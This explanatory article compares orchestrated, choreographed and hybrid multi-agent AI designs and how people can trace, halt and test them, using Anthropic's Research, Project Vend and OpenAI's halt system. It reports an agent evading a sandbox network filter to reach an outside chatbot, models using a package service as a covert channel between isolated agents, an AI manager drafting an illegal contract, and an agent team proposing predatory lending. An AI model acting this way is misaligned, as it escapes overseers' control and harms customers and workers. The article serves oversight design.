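# Orchestration, choreography and hybrid coordination of AI agents, and how each can be overseen

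## Three ways to coordinate agents, and what an overseer needs from each

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a search engine or a payment system, observes the result and plans again. A multi-agent system contains several agents that can affect one another, for example by sending a direct message or by writing a file that another agent reads. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, counts both as links, so two agents that never exchange a message can still form one system.

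In orchestration, one controller (the orchestrator) assigns the work, receives the results and decides what happens next. An agent that the orchestrator starts for one bounded task is a subagent. Choreography has no controller, and each agent decides how to react to shared events or shared state (files, databases or documents that several agents read and write). In hybrid coordination, a controller directs part of the work and the agents settle the rest among themselves. The builder's choice among the three affects where failures start, how they spread, what record they leave and who can stop them. It therefore affects oversight, which is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene in time.

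### One refund, three designs

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund $240 for a coat. An identity agent checks that the person asking owns the account, a policy agent applies the shop's return rules, and a payment agent sends the money. In the choreographed version, the agents use a message bus, a shared channel where they publish events and receive the types they subscribe to. In the hybrid version, the coat turns out to have been a gift, and two of the agents work out how to handle that in a shared case file.

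| Step | Orchestration | Choreography | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer → orchestrator: refund request | Web form → bus: "refund requested" | Customer → orchestrator: refund request |
| 2 | Orchestrator → identity agent: account details | Bus → identity and policy agents: "refund requested" | Orchestrator → case file: request and open questions |
| 3 | Identity agent → orchestrator: identity confirmed | Identity agent → bus: "identity confirmed" | Identity agent → case file: customer is not the buyer |
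| 4 | Orchestrator → policy agent: order and reason | Policy agent → bus: "refund approved, $240" | Policy agent → case file: refund allowed, to the buyer's card only |
| 5 | Policy agent → orchestrator: approved, $240 | Bus → payment agent: both results | Identity agent → case file: buyer's card confirmed |
| 6 | Orchestrator → payment agent: pay $240 | Payment agent → bus: "refund paid" | Orchestrator, after reading the file → payment agent: pay $240 to that card |
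| 7 | Payment agent → orchestrator: receipt | Bus → web form: "refund paid" | Payment agent → orchestrator: receipt |
| 8 | Orchestrator → customer: confirmation | Web form → customer: confirmation | Orchestrator → customer: confirmation |

Under orchestration, every message starts or ends at the controller, so a manager who wants to approve all refunds above $200 has one obvious place to put that rule. Under choreography, the rule "pay only after both checks" is in the payment agent. If a developer subscribes that agent to "refund approved" but forgets "identity confirmed", every agent still follows its instructions and every honest customer still gets the right refund, so the mistake stays hidden until the first impostor applies.

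In the hybrid, the controller handles the payment, which is the hardest step to reverse, and the agents work out the awkward part directly with each other. Anthropic's developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists a similar mixture as common in production, with an orchestrator for the overall workflow and shared state for a subtask that needs a lot of collaboration.

### Where the words come from

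The terms "orchestration" and "choreography" were in use before language-model agents existed. In the early 2000s, companies wanted to combine web services, programs that other firms' software could call over the internet, into business processes such as purchasing. In *Web Services Orchestration and Choreography*, Peltz (2003) used the terms to distinguish two aspects of this work. Orchestration referred to an executable process that "always represents control from one party's perspective". Choreography tracked the messages among several parties, each of which described its own part.

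Peltz's example is a purchasing service that takes a buyer's request, asks three suppliers for quotes in parallel and assembles a proposal. In BPEL, a process language from Microsoft, IBM and others, that sequence is a program that an engine runs for the purchasing service. In WSCI, a specification from Sun, SAP, BEA and Intalio, each partner instead publishes an interface that covers only its visible messages, and no single process manages the exchange.

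Even then, Peltz conceded that the terms overlap somewhat, and BPEL could describe both kinds of process. In August 2002 Martin Chapman of Oracle wrote to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, quoting a correspondent who said BPEL had previously been called WS-Orchestration and then WS-Choreography. The correspondent attributed the name changes to marketing and sometimes politics.

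W3C then gave choreography a more precise meaning. *Web Services Choreography Description Language Version 1.0* (2005) describes the behaviour of all the participants "from a global viewpoint", which W3C's primer explains is neutral and belongs to no one party. In an announcement carried by Cover Pages (2004), W3C argued that modelling from a global viewpoint lets developers take account of race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of several events comes first. The language never advanced beyond a candidate standard, and W3C closed the working group in 2009, but research on programming languages continued to use the idea.

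### Choreography as a protocol

In this strict sense, a choreography is a protocol that somebody writes down for all the parties before any of them acts. Choreographic programming turns such a protocol into software. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, built a version for language-model agents. In a notation close to theirs, the refund looks like this:

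```
msg Desk(request) -> Identity(request)
act Identity: verified = check_identity(request)
if verified@Identity then {
  msg Identity(request) -> Policy(request)
  act Policy: (approved, amount) = check_policy(request)
  if approved@Policy then {
    msg Policy(amount) -> Payment(amount)
    act Payment: receipt = pay(amount)
    msg Payment(receipt) -> Desk(answer)
  } else {
    msg Policy("outside policy") -> Desk(answer)
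  }
} else {
  msg Identity("not confirmed") -> Desk(answer)
}
```

A `msg` line sends a message. An `act` line is local work, which may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a decision by a person. `@Identity` names the participant that takes a decision. Software then derives a local program for each participant, a step called projection. It keeps the lines that concern that participant and splits each message into a send in the sender's program and a receive in the receiver's. The payment agent's program waits for a yes or no from Identity. On a yes, it waits for a yes or no from Policy. On another yes, it receives the amount, pays it and sends the receipt to the desk. Projection adds these yes-or-no messages, which are not in the protocol above, because the payment agent has no other way to learn which branch the others have taken.

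This construction rules out deadlock, in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed. Bollig and colleagues define deadlock freedom to mean that every partial run the local programs can reach can be extended to a complete run. They also proved that the local programs can produce every run of the protocol, and that every complete run of the local programs is a run of the protocol once the added control messages are removed. The proof assistant Lean checked these results. In the refund example, payment can therefore never happen before the identity check, however slow any of the agents is.

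A manager's approval would be one more `act` line before the payment, and projection would preserve that order. Whoever writes the protocol still has to choose the right order. In Bollig and colleagues' first example, a human reviewer's critique goes to the participant that writes the final summary, and the plan under review can be carried out before the reviewer has finished. Anyone who reads the protocol can notice this problem before the system runs, which seems to be the main advantage for oversight.

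(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Anyone who reads the protocol can notice this before the system runs, which is the method's main attraction for oversight.")

The guarantee covers only coordination. Bollig and colleagues exclude the correctness of model outputs, tool results and the overall task, so an identity agent can believe an impostor without breaking the protocol. The method also assumes the participants cooperate. In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) point out that a choreography between a bookseller and a buyer fixes who sends a price to whom, but gives neither side a reason to follow it. Their language also describes each party's choices, preferences and assumptions about the world, so the parties can analyse the protocol as a game before they join. The work is preliminary, and it matters most where the agents have different owners.

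### Choreography as mere reaction

Developers of AI agents now usually use "choreography" more loosely. Guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes choreography among small conventional programs, in which each program processes the messages in its own queue and handles its own errors, with no central mechanism. AWS applies the same pattern to agents, where each component publishes events that trigger the next action. There is no global protocol, so the order of work results from the agents' separate subscriptions and instructions.

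An overseer who moves from the strict sense to this one no longer has a document to check the system against. Nobody can prove before a run that payment will wait for the identity check. The log later shows which events occurred, but there is no record of which ones should have, so a skipped check is easy to miss. Human approval also has no guaranteed place in the sequence.

*DPBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compete for shared resources, suggests that letting agents talk first does little to prevent deadlock. When agents claimed resources simultaneously after one round of messages, 26 of 30 trials ended in deadlock, and the messages brought no statistically significant improvement. When the agents took turns, four of the six tested had no deadlocks. The classical remedies, such as making every agent pick up resources in the same fixed order, are rules that someone has to impose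 on the whole group.

Loose choreography comes in two forms, a message bus and shared state. A message bus still has a central component, the router that delivers events. Anthropic warns that the system fails silently if the router drops or misclassifies an event, and halts entirely if the router fails. Shared state has no router in between, so the other agents carry on when one stops. Its typical problem is a reactive loop, in which one agent writes a finding, another responds, the first responds to that, and the exchange uses up money without converging. Anthropic recommends an explicit stopping condition, such as a time limit or an agent assigned to declare the work finished.

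### Two kinds of orchestrator

AWS's *Orchestration models* distinguishes rule-based orchestration, in which developers define the workflow in advance, from orchestration by agents that reason and plan. A rule-based orchestrator runs the identity check on every refund because its program has no way to skip it. An agent orchestrator can help a customer who has lost the order number, but it can also wrongly decide that the check is unnecessary. Anthropic also notes that a lead agent often loses details when findings pass through it several times.

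Bollig and colleagues offer a middle option, in which a language model writes the workflow at run time and projection turns it into deadlock-free programs. The workflow itself may still be bad. Reid and colleagues advise developers to ask first whether a fixed workflow would be enough, and for a routine refund it probably would.

### What oversight needs

People responsible for any of these systems need a record of the run, a way to attribute outcomes, the power to stop the system or undo its actions, and tests of the whole system as well as its parts.

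Reid and colleagues say the record, or trace, should contain each agent's actions, handoffs (the passing of work or information between agents), intermediate outputs and relevant context. An orchestrator's transcript contains much of this, but a subagent may return only a summary, so an overseer also needs the subagent's own log. On a bus, hundreds of refunds may overlap, so each event needs a request number that links it to the right customer. In 2003, Peltz described such correlation identifiers as common practice. With shared state, a version history shows what each agent wrote but usually not what it had read.

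Attribution means working out which agent, step or interaction caused an outcome, and who is accountable for it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways it can fail: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists. As an example of the third, suppose the identity agent accepts a matching name and postcode because the sum is small, the policy agent waives the receipt because the identity is confirmed, and the payment agent accepts a new card because both checks passed. Each decision is defensible, but together they send the money to an impostor. Better logging would not identify one agent at fault, which is why Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to named roles beforehand.

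Overseers need both the authority and the technical means to stop a system. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to halt an agent, revoke its tools and roll back staged actions. When an orchestrator is halted, the shutdown has to reach its subagents too, or they may keep running. In a choreography, someone has to know which agent to stop, and events already in a queue may still set off payments later. To undo completed steps, Peltz describes compensating transactions, in which each operation has a reverse operation that a coordinator can call if the process fails. Loose choreography has no coordinator, so developers have to build the reversal into the agents' own reactions. Some steps can't be fully reversed. For example, a shop may never recover $240 from an impostor.

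Testing has to cover the assembled system because agents that are safe individually can fail together. The identity, policy and payment agents could each pass every test while the missing subscription went unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend running the agents in a sandbox in their planned deployment configuration, then injecting faults such as delayed responses, corrupted outputs and unavailable agents. For the refund, a tester could withhold the identity result and check whether the refund is paid anyway. The human reviewers should be tested too, for instance by adding known-bad refunds to their approval queue. One clean run is weak evidence because the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, and the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents.

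## A lead agent directing subagents: Anthropic's Research system

Research is a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude that answers questions by searching the web, a user's Google Workspace files and other connected sources. Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains the design. A lead agent, which is a language model, orchestrates the system. Anthropic decided against a fixed workflow because nobody can predict the steps of open-ended research.

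### One query from plan to citations

One of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent begins by thinking through an approach and saving a plan to external memory. It saves the plan because its context window, the text it can take into account at once, is limited to 200,000 tokens (word fragments). The software truncates text beyond that limit, so a plan kept only in the context window could be lost partway through the job.

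The lead then divides the question and starts three to five subagents at once. Anthropic found that each one needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The sector has about 70 companies, so the lead might assign 14 to each of five subagents. A good instruction would ask the subagent to find the current directors of its 14 companies in the companies' own filings and list them in a table with a source for every name. It would also tell the subagent to ignore former directors and all other companies.

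The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context window. After each result, a subagent assesses what it has found, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. It can also use three or more tools at the same time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Each subagent returns its findings, in this case a table of names, to the lead agent, while the pages it read stay in its own context.

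The lead waits for all the subagents to finish, then combines their findings and decides whether they are sufficient. If a table is missing two companies, for example, the lead can start another subagent to find them, or change its strategy. Once it has enough information, it passes everything to a citation agent, which goes through the report and the source documents to find where each claim needs a citation. The user then receives the finished report.

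### Gains and costs in 2025

With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, but the gain appears to be relative. In that case, if the single agent scored 40, the system would have scored about 76. On the board-member question, the system found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

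In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic considered the extra tokens worthwhile only for valuable tasks.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from coordination and how much from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The company attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their ability to use enough tokens on a problem. A single agent given four times as many tokens might have closed part of the gap, although it would have had to fit the work into one context window. Google researchers have since compared the token overhead of several designs under controlled conditions.

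These figures describe models and software from 2025, when Anthropic already saw a weakness in the design. While the lead waited for its subagents, it couldn't steer them, they couldn't coordinate with one another, and one slow search could delay the whole system. By April 2026, Anthropic was describing a different arrangement in Claude Code, its coding agent. The main agent writes code itself, sends subagents into the background to search a large codebase or investigate separate questions, and receives their results as it works. Anthropic also describes teams whose members take tasks from a shared queue and keep running across many assignments, so they build up knowledge of their part of the work.

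### What one controller gives an overseer

The lead's plan sets out in one document what the system is about to do. For the board-member question, a reviewer could quickly see that the plan left out a group of companies or included former directors. Loose choreography has no such document. But the lead can revise the plan after each round of results, so a reviewer who reads only the first version may miss what the system does later.

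A builder can also add an approval step at this point. The software could show the user the plan and wait for consent before starting any subagents, which would avoid wasting much work on a bad plan. But this step covers only what passes through the lead, and the subagents call tools themselves. A subagent with an email tool, for example, could send a message without going through the lead first. A builder who wants one approval point for risky actions has to reserve the risky tools for the lead or build the approval into the tools.

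The lead is also the obvious place to halt the work. In the 2025 design, no subagent is searching between rounds, so a reviewer who stops the lead then stops the investigation. Claude Code has no such pause, because its subagents may be running at any time.

All three advantages depend on the lead making good decisions. A controller can approve the wrong thing, as the AI manager did in Project Vend, Anthropic's shop experiment.

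### What the summaries leave out

Anthropic describes the essence of search as compression, and the subagents do most of the compressing. If five subagents each read 100,000 tokens of web pages and return 1,000, the lead works from 1% of what they read. This is useful because no single context window could hold all 500,000 tokens, but anyone who reads only the lead's log sees the subagents' summaries rather than the pages they read.

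Some of the information lost when a subagent reports back matters for oversight. A subagent may find two conflicting filings about a director and report only the newer one, or it may guess after a page fails to load. In either case, the table it returns would look the same as one from a subagent that had no trouble. The citation agent lets readers check the report's claims against the sources, but it can't restore a conflict that a subagent left out.

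The lead is also a bottleneck for information passing between subagents. In an example from Anthropic's 2026 guide, several subagents review a proposed software change. The security subagent finds a flaw in how the program authenticates users that affects the architecture subagent's analysis. The two cannot communicate directly, so the security subagent has to include the finding in its summary, and the lead has to recognise that the architecture subagent needs it and pass it on in enough detail. In the 2025 Research design, the architecture subagent might already have finished by then, because the lead saw no results until every subagent in the set had finished.

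In the June 2025 post, Anthropic recommends a partial remedy for what it calls the "game of telephone". Subagents save their full output to a file system and send the lead only a short reference. The lead, another agent or a human reviewer can then open the original. This works best for structured outputs such as code, reports and charts. The files contain only what the subagent wrote down, so a reviewer still needs its trace to see which pages it read and which it rejected. If other subagents can read the files, the files also become shared state, and the system moves some way towards a hybrid.

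Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody planned. A Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes one case. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, according to the report, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used it as a message board between agents that the company had meant to keep apart. A reviewer who read only the messages to and from the lead agent could miss such contact.

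### How Anthropic found the early failures

Early versions of Research started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and others distracted one another with too many updates. Vague instructions also caused problems. When a lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 chip crisis in the car industry, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Such duplication wastes money and can mislead a reader, who may take two matching summaries as independent confirmation when both subagents ran the same searches.

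Anthropic's engineers found these problems partly by building simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools and watching the agents work step by step. They soon saw agents continue after they had enough results, write overly long search queries and choose the wrong tools. These problems may not be visible in a finished report, which may be correct even if the system took ten times as many steps as it needed.

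After the release, users complained that agents were missing obvious information. The engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor choice of source or a failed tool, since all three can produce the same thin summary. They added full tracing to the live system, which let them see why agents failed and fix the causes systematically. This is probably the most useful evidence in the post for oversight, because Anthropic had built and controlled the whole system and still couldn't explain these failures from the outputs.

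Anthropic also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. This monitoring could reveal that a lead agent had started 50 subagents, but would be much less likely to reveal that one of them had misread a document. An organisation that runs agents on its own data can also keep the contents of conversations, and would need to for high-stakes work.

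Human testers noticed that the early agents preferred content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, to more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The automated evaluations had missed this. Anthropic then added guidance on source quality to the prompts. Even a small change to the lead agent's instructions can alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so a developer has to retest the whole system after a fix like this. Anthropic's engineers began with only about 20 test queries, which was enough when one change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, but a set that small would be poorly suited to finding rare failures.

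### Stopping the lead and its subagents

If someone ends the lead's loop, the subagents' loops may continue, because a loop is not designed to depend on the agent that started it. Similarly, in an operating system, programs can keep running as orphans after the program that launched them ends. An orphaned subagent keeps spending money and using its tools, even though the agent that was waiting for its results no longer exists. In a research system, this may only waste searches, but an orphaned coding agent could keep editing files after its operator believes the work has stopped.

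Anthropic doesn't describe a shutdown procedure for Research in its post. The standard engineering solution is recursive shutdown, in which a stop order passes from each agent to all the agents it has started, then to the agents those have started, and so on. In outline:

```
stop(run):
  run.stopping = true          # no new agents, no retries
  stop_tree(run.lead)

stop_tree(agent):
  cancel the agent's model calls and tool calls
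  for each child in registry.children(agent):
    stop_tree(child)
  confirm that the agent has ended, or kill its process
```

The registry lists which agent started which. The software has to keep it outside the lead because it may otherwise be lost if the lead crashes. The first line of the procedure is there to keep agents from starting new subagents while the shutdown is still stopping the old ones.

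Anthropic built Research to resume from the point where an error occurred, and to notify agents when a tool fails so they can try another approach. This helps when a website goes down, but a lead agent might treat a subagent that a person has stopped as another failure and start a replacement. The software therefore has to distinguish a deliberate stop from a fault, and it must not resume a stopped run from its last checkpoint without permission.

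Recursive shutdown works only if someone orders it, so time limits are needed for problems that nobody notices. The whole run needs its own deadline as well as limits on individual subagents, because the lead can start a new subagent whenever one reaches its limit. The developer also has to decide what happens when time runs out. For loops in which one agent checks another's work, Anthropic recommends a maximum number of iterations and then a fallback, such as passing the case to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats.

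A cap on the number of agents limits how much can go wrong before a deadline. Anthropic addressed the 50-subagent problem with rules in the prompts: one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research. These rules help the lead decide how many subagents and calls to use, but it can still misjudge a query, so a hard cap belongs in the code that starts subagents, where the lead can't override it.

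The cap should apply to the whole run. If every agent may start five others, three levels of delegation below the lead can contain 155 subagents without any agent exceeding its own limit. With a total cap of ten subagents and a 15-minute deadline, an overseer knows in advance that the subagents can do at most 150 minutes of work combined, even if every other safeguard fails.

### OpenAI's central halt system

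An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how long it can take to stop an agent without good mechanisms for stopping it. During a training run, an agent got around a sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

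*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes OpenAI's current approach, including a central system for tracking and stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes that system separately, says it connects every research workload in which a model produces output, including agents that run during training and evaluation. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

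The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so, as 日本時事新聞 explains, it works whether or not a researcher has written a stop function into an individual program. This gets around the orphan problem, because a subagent that has lost its lead still needs a model to choose its next step and can do nothing new once the infrastructure stops supplying one. For the same reason, the method doesn't require an orchestrator. It could also stop a choreographed system, provided that all the agents' models ran on infrastructure under the same control. To stop only one run, operators need to know which model calls belong to it, so every subagent's calls have to carry the run's identity.

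The 35-second delay comes from caching. The infrastructure checks whether a job has permission to use a model and stores the answer for a short time, so a job can continue briefly on an old approval. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The company has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one step every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 more steps before the halt was complete.

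OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if Control Room fails, so an agent can't escape oversight by disabling it. However, a fault in Control Room could interrupt all the research that depends on it. That risk seems reasonable for the most capable models. A hospital or power company that relied on agents for continuous work might need a different arrangement, with staff ready to take over.

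The 35-second figure isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September. It starts when somebody decides to intervene, whereas the September figure starts with the alert and includes the time staff took to investigate and decide, which a faster switch can't shorten. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a research job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay for one clear type of breach, but a person still has to read the trace in ambiguous cases. Halting model output also doesn't stop programs that an agent has already launched through a tool, so they may keep running until someone ends them separately.

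## When the controller is at fault: Project Vend's AI manager

A lead agent is a convenient place for approvals, and a builder short of human reviewers may want it to give the approvals itself, which would make the controller an overseer too. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, tried a version of this in a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, an agent named Claudius ran the shop alone. Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes on balances and cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Claudius lost money over time. It gave discounts indiscriminately, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the partners moved Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet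 4 and later 4.5), improved its tools and put a manager over it.

### What the manager approved

The manager, Seymour Cash, was a second agent running on the same underlying model as Claudius. It had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, ruled out margins below 50% and added, "All financial decisions require CEO approval." Claudius kept dealing with customers itself, so Cash had looser control than the lead agent in Research has over its subagents, although officially every exception had to go through Cash.

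After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently. But it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals and an approval rate of nearly 90%.

A high approval rate could mean that most of the requests were sound. The bigger problem is that refunds tripled and store credits doubled as discounts fell. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs $10, so one extra refund cancels out the savings from five avoided discounts. Anthropic reports how often these happened but not what they cost, so the net effect is unclear. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. One possible explanation for the move from discounts to refunds is that Cash's rule covered only prices. A check on profit,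 the shop's actual aim, would have counted discounts, refunds and credits together.

Cash also missed a legal problem. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Cash drafted the terms: 400 pounds at $0.65, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the customer paying it if the price fell. The US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another staff member pointed this out. The second layer of review added nothing here because the reviewer was helping to write the contract.

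In another episode, Claudius responded to reports of shoplifting by offering an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone told Claudius it had no authority to hire, it answered that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway. Having a manager allowed Claudius to pass on responsibility for the decision.

Cash's position wasn't secure either. During a vote on the manager's name, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how one group had voted, then announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control and give the post to Cash. An attacker who can talk a worker agent into recognising a different controller doesn't need to persuade the real one. The software should define who the controller is, so that no conversation can change it.

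### Conversations that ran all night

Anthropic's staff sometimes came in to find that the two agents had chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of supposed achievement, and Claudius replied by celebrating the same thing at greater length. Each agent praised the other's previous message, and neither ended the conversation.

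This resembles the reactive loops that can occur when agents share state, except that one of the agents was supposed to be in charge. A manager can't be relied on to break a loop it is part of. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped the rambling, but a limit on messages without a new order or sale would have been a simpler safeguard.

### What procedures and tools achieved

Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. The inventory system showed what the shop had paid for each item, and payment links let Claudius collect money before placing an order. Anthropic also gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so a person was involved in every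 purchase.

A third agent, Clothius, took over Claudius's work on custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Anthropic considers it a more successful addition than the CEO, Cash, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Cash was there to judge Claudius's decisions but had much the same weaknesses.

Anthropic kept changing the models, prompts and tools during Project Vend, and staff grew tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the shop's profits. The evidence about what Cash approved is stronger than any estimate of Cash's effect on the business.

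Andon Labs has since given AI managers more to do. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 it was running several businesses in which a lead agent acted as chief executive and subagents handled procurement, customer communications and logistics. At a café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. At a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so a human organisation is responsible if the agent makes a mistake like Claudius's $10 offer.

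### Why a second copy is a weak check

For a bad decision to get past a manager, the worker has to make it and the manager has to miss it:

P(error gets through) = P(worker errs) × P(manager misses it, given that the worker erred)

Suppose the worker gets 10% of requests wrong. If the manager misses one in ten of those errors, only 1% of requests still go wrong. But if it misses 80% of them, 8% go wrong, and the extra agent has removed only a fifth of the errors. The final error rate depends on how well the manager does on the cases the worker gets wrong, rather than on its overall accuracy. A manager built on the same model will probably do worst on those cases.

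*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Using a different model therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Reid and colleagues explain that models from different companies often learn from overlapping data and go through similar training.

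Conformity, unlike shared blind spots, develops as agents exchange messages. Reid and colleagues connect it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Each agent that accepts a claim also adds to the pressure on the others to accept it. In the shop, Claudius passed requests for leniency to Cash, often after it had already given in to the customer. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because training the models to be helpful made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". It reports no trial of a manager built on another company's model, so Project Vend can't show how much of the trouble was due to shared blind spots and how much to agreeableness.

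Adding agents doesn't necessarily average these biases out. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or even reverse a model's preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. A test with one manager and one worker may therefore be little help in predicting how a manager with 20 workers would behave.

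### Controllers' mistakes in other systems

One shop is weak evidence about controllers in general. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined failures in four kinds of orchestrated system: research report writing, coding, web browsing and answering questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o was the orchestrator in all four. Human annotators attributed each failure either to the orchestrator, for errors in planning and assigning work, or to a subagent, for errors in using tools. On average, they attributed 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator, ranging from about 64% in the browser system to 79% in the retrieval system. Orchestrators often lost track of the task's progress, then repeated steps or stopped too early.

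The orchestrator takes part in every run and makes many of the decisions, so its large share of the failures doesn't prove that it is less reliable per decision. Zhu and colleagues add that orchestrators often compensate for a subagent's mistake by replanning, which puts more strain on them, so some failures that the annotators attributed to the orchestrator may have begun with a subagent.

Their main experiment avoids the problem of assigning blame by keeping the subagents the same across 679 tasks and changing only the model that directed them. The success rate ranged from 7% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 reached only 12%, though it scored 93 out of 100 on a measure of detecting and recovering from subagents' errors. A controller can apparently be good at spotting its workers' faults and still misdirect the job as a whole. GPT-5 also got more steps right when set to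 reason less (30% against 25%), perhaps because its own long reasoning crowded out the instructions and reports in its context. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

Orchestrators matter partly because the other agents build on their plan. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced errors through a fixed sequence of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the planner's error rate was the best predictor of failure. On the set drawn from standardised exams, that rate ranged from 7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner to 40% with GPT-4o.

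Barrak's scoring rule contributes to this result. When the planner makes an error and neither the executor nor the critic fixes it, the rule counts the error against the planner alone. An overseer should be as worried about the failed reviews as about the bad plan.

Barrak's figures also allow a rough comparison between reviewers. GPT-4o was the planner in two of the sequences. If its errors were split evenly between them, it got about 14 of the 127 programming questions wrong in each. When GPT-4o was also the executor and critic, 14 final answers were wrong, so the reviews made no net improvement. When Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic, only one was wrong. On 283 logic questions, the all-GPT-4o sequence again ended with as many errors as the planner had made, about 81, while the mixed sequence ended with 55. On the exam questions, however, GPT-4o corrected many of its own errors.

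Much of the benefit of mixing models here probably came from including Gemini, which was the strongest of the three models on every test. On the exam questions, three Geminis in a row beat every mixed sequence. A reviewer model from another company helps only if it is good enough to catch what the planner missed.

### When no agent sees the whole

A controller that divides up a task also decides what each worker knows about it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether this changes how agents behave. They gave teams and single agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.1, 12 tasks that each set a business goal against ethical considerations. In ten tasks, the team was a simulated consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a project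 manager divided a software job among coding agents.

On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, many of whom had low incomes and paid a lot in late fees and refinancing. The single agent refused to target them and proposed a different strategy. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, on scales from 0 to 1. The team proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes, steering them into repeated refinancing and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

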